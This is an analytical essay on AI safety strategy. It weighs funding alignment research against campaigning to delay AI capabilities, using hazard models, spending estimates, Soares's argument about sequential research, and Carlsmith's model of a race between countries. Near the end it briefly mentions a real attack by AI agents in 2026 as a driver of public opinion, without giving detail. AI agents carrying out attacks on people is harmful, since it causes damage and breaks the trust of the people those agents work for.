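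The argument is weaker if most of the danger is step hazard. If developing a technology carries a 10% risk no matter when it happens, developing it ten years earlier doesn't change the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. The hazard in year t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², which represents safety measures that improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, catastrophe is certain.

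The main result in *Existential Risk and Growth* concerns speeding up all technology together, including alignment research. Doubling the speed of everything wouldn't change the chance of solving alignment before AI reaches the dangerous threshold, but it would shorten humanity's exposure to other dangers. Slowing everything equally would be a mistake because it would prolong that exposure. This result doesn't count against slowing capabilities alone, which is possible in a deadline model because safety research advances on its own schedule while capability progress determines when AI reaches the threshold.

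### Where values decide and where facts do

Binder's condition separates disagreements about values from disagreements about safety progress. Values determine which hazard to use. If only existing people count, the hazard is their death rate, about 2.5% a year. If all future generations count, it is the chance of extinction from other causes, perhaps 0.1%. The proportional gain from a year of delay is a question of fact, and the table takes it from the cases worked out earlier, without a deployment lag.

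| Case | Chance of success | Gain from a year, in points | Proportional gain | Worth it for existing people? | Worth it for all generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is one year away | 0.2% | 2.5 | More than tenfold | Yes | Yes |
| Standing example | 33% | 4.1 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold as late as the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects AGI | 88% | 1.5 | 1.7% | No | Yes |
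| Standing example, but each year of delay also delays the solution by 0.9 years | 33% | 0.4 | 1.2% | No | Yes |
| Standing example, but only 9.8% of late solutions are catastrophic | 93% | 0.4 | 0.4% | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, someone who cares only about people alive today should want a year's delay as much as someone who cares about the next billion years. Any disagreement between them about the delay must come from the facts, such as how close AI is or whether research would continue during the delay. In the last three rows, they can agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions.

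Moral views also matter more as a delay gets longer. In the standing example, existing people gain from roughly the first 15 years of a fixed delay, while future generations gain from the first 29. Nearly all current proposals are for less than 15 years, so in that example people who prioritize either group could support the same policy. But if safety research depends mainly on better AI, as in the fourth row, existing people lose from even a one-year delay. Evidence about how much alignment work researchers can do with today's models could therefore settle part of a dispute that often looks purely moral.

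## What a year costs on each side

Delaying dangerous capabilities by a year adds as much margin as solving alignment a year sooner, so the next dollar or hour of work should go wherever it adds more margin. Progress on each side gets harder as people use up the easy options. Once another dollar or hour would add the same margin on either side, they should put resources into both.

If each year of delay also postpones the solution by b years, it adds only 1 − b years of margin, so gaining margin through delay costs more. When b is 0.5, a year of delay has to cost half as much as finishing the solution a year sooner to be equally good value.

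The price also depends on who is paying.

| Who pays | For faster safety research | For delay |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Skilled people and computing power | Lost AI services, postponed medical and economic gains, enforcement |
| A developer | Staff and computing power that could have gone into products | Lost sales and a smaller lead over rivals |
| A funder | Grants | A campaign to persuade others, who bear the rest of the cost |

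Delay can therefore be the cheapest option for a funder and the most expensive one for society.

### The price of a faster solution

Suppose that the speed of safety research rises with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money doubles the speed. If T years of work remain at the current speed, finishing a year early means working T/(T − 1) times as fast, which takes

(T/(T − 1))²

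times the yearly budget. The field pays this higher budget for one year less, so the total cost rises by less than the yearly cost. The last column replaces the square root with the power 0.3, which Cook and Corlouer guessed for safety research in 2022. Their 90% range was 0.1 to 0.6, so the square root is a fairly hopeful assumption.

| Years of work left | Yearly budget needed to finish a year early | Extra total cost, in today's yearly budgets | Yearly budget needed with the power 0.3 |
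|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 times | 1.1 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 1.44 times | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 2.25 times | 1.5 | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.0 | 10 times |

With six years of work left, for example, finishing one year early would mean spending 1.44 times today's yearly budget for five years, a total of 7.2 of today's yearly budgets instead of 6. Each further year saved costs more. The second adds 1.8 yearly budgets, the third adds 3 and the fourth adds 6.

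### How much the field spends

The entire AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to an estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Single organizations now raise more than that. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

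The funders' own figures suggest rapid growth. In 2025 the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million, 86% of it to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The bulletin projects about $350 million from Longview in 2026 by doubling the amount it directed in the first half of the year. It also lists plans for $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year.

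Those three add up to nearly half a billion dollars. The sum leaves out other large funders and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, but it also relies on plans and a half-year figure. As a rough check, the 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025 would cost $330 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. So $0.5 billion a year is probably the right order of magnitude for work outside the companies. At that budget, with six years of work left, finishing one year early adds $0.6 billion to the total cost, and finishing four years early instead of three adds another $3 billion.

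The budget may soon be far larger. Stan puts the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and ties it to two stock market listings. By the square-root rule, 80 times the budget would make research about nine times as fast and finish six years of work in eight months. That speedup is unlikely because the field couldn't hire and train enough good researchers that quickly, but it suggests that money may soon stop being the main limit.

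Much of this money depends on how well AI companies do, so a delay that hurt them could shrink safety budgets too. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that their valuations or revenues will fall by about 80% within two years. One person he consulted cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Another comment in Chen's notes was that losing this money might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That seems right if slow technical progress causes the crash, but a delay that people impose to allow more safety research is worth little if it takes away the money for that research.

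### Work that money can't speed up

The budget calculation fails if some of the work has to be done in sequence and can't be sped up. Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that this is true of the most important alignment work. The earlier example of four pieces that take 25 years each comes from his essay.

Soares expects the study of a finished AI system to divide up well, because many people could observe it at the same time. He thinks theory is much harder to divide. Scientific fields often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation knows enough to understand the problem and is young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts they could fit into five years, however many people worked on it.

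He criticizes the hope that researchers will move into alignment in large numbers once dangerous AI is close. They would add many researcher-years of work but hardly any calendar years. So research that brings AI closer in exchange for some progress on alignment is a bad trade, because it uses up calendar time to get work that a bigger field could have done anyway.

Even a mild version of this limit makes finishing early more expensive. Suppose two of the six remaining years of work can't be sped up. To finish a year early, the field has to fit the other four years of work into three, which takes 1.78 times the usual budget for that part, instead of the 1.44 times it would take without the limit. Finishing two years early takes 4 times the budget, three years early takes 16 times, and four years early is impossible on any budget.

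One reply was that Soares assumes someone already knows how to assign researchers to problems. If nobody knows which theoretical questions matter, experiments that many people run at once could reveal them and would then also save calendar time.

Another commenter asked Soares to quantify the harm he saw in work that keeps real systems close to the frontier of what is possible. The commenter thought such work could lengthen the period that matters, between people understanding the basic form of human-level AI and strong superintelligence arriving, and that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Someone else expected the period to be negative, since people would probably build superintelligence before they understood the basic form of human-level AI.

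The disagreement is older than the essay. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* collects earlier claims by Eliezer Yudkowsky that safety research is less parallelizable, along with an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject them. Capability research has steps that must happen in order too, since training runs and experiments take time, so there is also a limit to how much sooner money can bring the threshold.

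Nobody has measured how much of the remaining alignment work has to be done in sequence. A funder can check whether good researchers would finish sooner with more money. Where they wouldn't, delay is the only way to gain more margin, even if it requires large sacrifices.

### What delay costs a developer

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual sales and its next model will raise them by 20%. A six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, more than twice what the whole safety field spends in a year.

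Lifland's group estimates that a six-week training pause like Anthropic's in November 2026 delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. If such a pause cost $1.2 billion, a year of delay at the same rate would cost about $170 billion. A developer that cared only about the margin should give the money to safety researchers instead. But the calculation leaves out the security and alignment work that Anthropic meant to do during those weeks.

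The value of a lost lead is harder to estimate. OpenAI said that its own pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. A rule that applies to every company prevents most of this loss, because customers can't switch to a rival that didn't wait. Some sales are then only delayed.

Countries face the same problem, but with no one above them to make the rule. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Your country has a good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

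Suppose that when neither country rushes, a surviving world is worth halfway between one your country leads and one its rival leads. Your country then does better by holding back whenever its rival does, as long as it values a surviving world led by the rival at more than 11% of one it leads itself. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. How much a country loses by delaying therefore depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do, and a credible agreement reduces the loss for both.

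Governments also have to enforce an agreement. Carlsmith thinks they have a lot of leverage because advanced AI needs computing power, which comes from a very specific supply chain. But research on algorithms would be hard to monitor, some countries might refuse to join, and attacks on forbidden projects could start a war. He is most worried that an international system of restraint would concentrate power over AI, or cause democracies to give up ground to authoritarian states.

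There is no reliable figure for any of these costs. Carlsmith cites the Allies' effort in the Second World War as an example of what people can do in an emergency. That effort cost about $6 trillion in today's money and involved 60 to 80 million personnel.

### What it costs to persuade people

A funder who wants a law pays only for the effort to pass it, but opponents spend money to stop it. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. It was trying to influence at least 48 races for the US Congress.

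At the same time, persuasion has become easier. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six. But AI wasn't a high priority for voters in another survey, who ranked it 22nd out of 39 issues.

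Suppose that a $100 million campaign, somewhat larger than those donations combined, would raise the chance of a one-year delay by 5 percentage points. It then costs 100/0.05 = $2,000 million, or $2 billion, per expected year of delay. To compare this with safety research, the funder needs the price of finishing slightly sooner. If six years of work remain at today's budget and research is already on course to finish in τ years, that price is

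$0.5 billion × (6/τ)² per year saved.

At $2 billion, the two prices are equal when τ is 3. The funder should therefore pay to speed up the research until it is on course to finish in three years, then pay for delay to gain any further margin.

| How much the campaign raises the chance of a one-year delay | Price per expected year of delay | How much sooner research should finish before the funder turns to delay |
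|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $10 billion | 4.7 years |
| 5 points | $2 billion | 3 years |
| 20 points | $0.5 billion | Not at all |

If b is 0.5, a year of margin from delay costs twice as much, and the answer in the middle row rises from 3 years to 3.9. But the main uncertainty is the campaign's effect, in the first column. A funder who thinks the same campaign has a 20-point effect should start with delay, while one who thinks it has a 1-point effect should put nearly everything into research. Nobody has good evidence about which is right, though the political mood of late 2026 makes the larger effect easier to believe than it was a year earlier.

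Society's calculation differs because it includes the cost of the delay itself. In Gan's scenario, the plans with a 12-month delay that kept both promises gave up about 4–13% of the value of AI services over five years. If we assume those services are worth $1 trillion, the delay costs roughly $40–130 billion. By the formula above, society should then prefer faster research until the research is on course to finish in about eight months. In practice, the need to do some work in sequence and a shortage of good researchers would limit the speedup long before that.

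Delay can still be worth its cost to society. In the running example, a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that saves 320 million lives on average, at about $400 each even if the delay costs $130 billion. The deaths of people waiting for cures that aligned AI would have found reduce this benefit. Still, when a year of margin is worth that much, society should use the cheaper option fully and then pay for the more expensive one too.

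### The argument for buying time

In their November 2022 essay *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly. They argued that half of the field should work on slowing AI down instead.

They had in mind talking to AI companies' staff and leaders, developing tests that show when a model is dangerous, and writing papers that turn abstract worries into concrete experiments. They expected companies to slow down if their leaders took the risk seriously and had something specific to do about it. They assumed that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years and that current alignment approaches probably wouldn't work.

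Larsen and colleagues mainly argue that a researcher who delays AI gives every other researcher more time, which is also the argument behind the earlier comparison of research with policy work. In a field of 600, an average researcher's year of work is worth about 15 hours of delay. They also thought that the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If a tenth of the field were 100 times as productive as the rest, an ordinary researcher's year would be worth only about 80 minutes of delay.

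Their rough estimate, which they were still revising when they published it, was that an hour spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. Under the full proposal, 150 people in a field of 300 would switch to buying time. If they did so for a year and every hour was equally productive, they would delay the threshold by 9 months to 2.5 years, or somewhat less if later research hours count for more. It's hard to see how 150 people outside the companies could have caused such a delay in 2022.

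A commenter called Linch objected early on that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. Buying time should therefore be about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, Linch argued, so only someone with an enormous talent for it should switch. Another commenter replied that the number of people advancing AI doesn't affect the comparison, because a researcher breaks even by buying only 0.3% of a year.

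The break-even delay depends only on the size of the safety field, but how hard it is to achieve depends on how many people are working against it and what they want. If safety were as easy to install as free software, AI companies would probably adopt it and might even be grateful. A delay goes against the interests of everyone whose job or investment depends on progress, though a law could bind them all without persuading each one.

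Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, wrote the longest critique. He thought that following its advice would make the world a lot worse, even though buying time was among the best things he could do himself. His concerns were mostly about side effects:

- People who spend their time on political advocacy might start to exaggerate or lie, and then lose the ability to think clearly about alignment.
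- Warnings about how powerful AI will be might attract people who want to take part in building it.
- Vague concern about safety might turn into a fight over who controls AI, as environmentalists' campaigns turned against nuclear power.
- Talented people had already joined AI companies to gain influence, and he thought they had mainly helped to build AI faster.

In effect, Habryka was saying that a poor attempt to buy time can do more harm than good, so the average result across many people may be far below what a few experts achieve. A safety researcher at an AI company had a similar concern. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI risk, and only two gave an argument that he didn't find clearly flawed. He expected that if hundreds of people tried to persuade others, most would spread bad arguments.

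Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that many of the projects could do harm. Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the leading companies might let a less careful one catch up. In a later discussion, he also accepted much of another critic's advice to identify and talk to the particular people who make the important decisions, instead of spreading concern widely. He still thought informing ordinary employees had value, because they might be the ones to notice a dangerous training run.

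Larsen has since moved on to a much larger version of the idea. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal relies on governments instead of persuasion inside companies, which avoids some of the 2022 objections but needs far more political support.

The critics were probably more right to warn about quality than to doubt that persuasion was possible at all. Public opinion shifted quickly in 2026, although a real attack by AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher seem to have contributed more to the shift than years of outreach. Carlsmith supports a serious effort to restrain AI but disagrees with advocates who want the field to give up on technical work. The decision rule supports the same view, since gaining a year on either side takes more effort as more people join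 it.

### Two models of a funder's budget

A funder also has to decide how fast to spend. In a simple model from 2021, a group of donors starts with a fixed amount of capital and doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Both quantities follow lognormal distributions. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research. Otherwise everyone survives, and any money left over still has value.

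| Median date of AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | At most 3% a year, mostly in the decades around the median date |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Short timelines favor fast spending in this model, which supports the common intuition. The best spending rates are low partly because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier version that gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend much more in each decade, sometimes everything. The model also assumes that any sum of money turns into research immediately, so it leaves out the high cost of finishing research in a hurry.

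Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in October 2022. Their funder can buy research, which makes AI safer if developers use it, and influence over how developers behave, through anything from personal contacts to laws. More of either raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. The funder gets nothing for money left over when AGI arrives. The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

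| How hard it is to make AGI go well | AGI expected in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

If safety is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance. If safety is hard but AGI is far away, saving makes more sense, because the money can grow until there is enough to make a difference.

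The funder splits the money roughly equally between research and influence in every case. That split depends on guesses about how well research and influence can replace each other. If they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper under the chosen inputs. If neither were much use without the other, the funder would have to spend quickly on influence, because the field already has more research than influence.

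Cook supplied the inputs, spending as little as five minutes on some of them. Doubling the budget raises progress by 23% for research and 15% for influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year, while influence loses 25% because the companies where a funder has friends may fall behind. A dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 because more people were competing for it.

The starting capital of $4 billion is out of date. It was a share of the money that donors in the effective altruism movement were thought to have, and more than half of that was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. The median date for AGI came from Metaculus, where it was 2040 at the time and 2030 four years later. The 2030 column is therefore the most relevant one today, but it is based on eight years of preparation, and only four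 are left.

A reviewer found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a late warning seemed to depend on whether the user entered the money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending, so this error affects the estimated benefit of a "fire alarm" more than the rates in the table. The reviewer also pointed out that the model has only one funder, while real funders react to one another.

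Neither model lets the funder change the date of AGI, so the equal split doesn't settle how much to spend on delay. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence helps only by getting developers to handle AGI more safely when it comes. They expected that if influence could also delay AGI, the model would shift spending toward influence. But they didn't expect a large shift if AGI was close, because they thought funders could then do little to delay it. Funders who now think a campaign could win a year's delay have reason to put more than half their money into influence.
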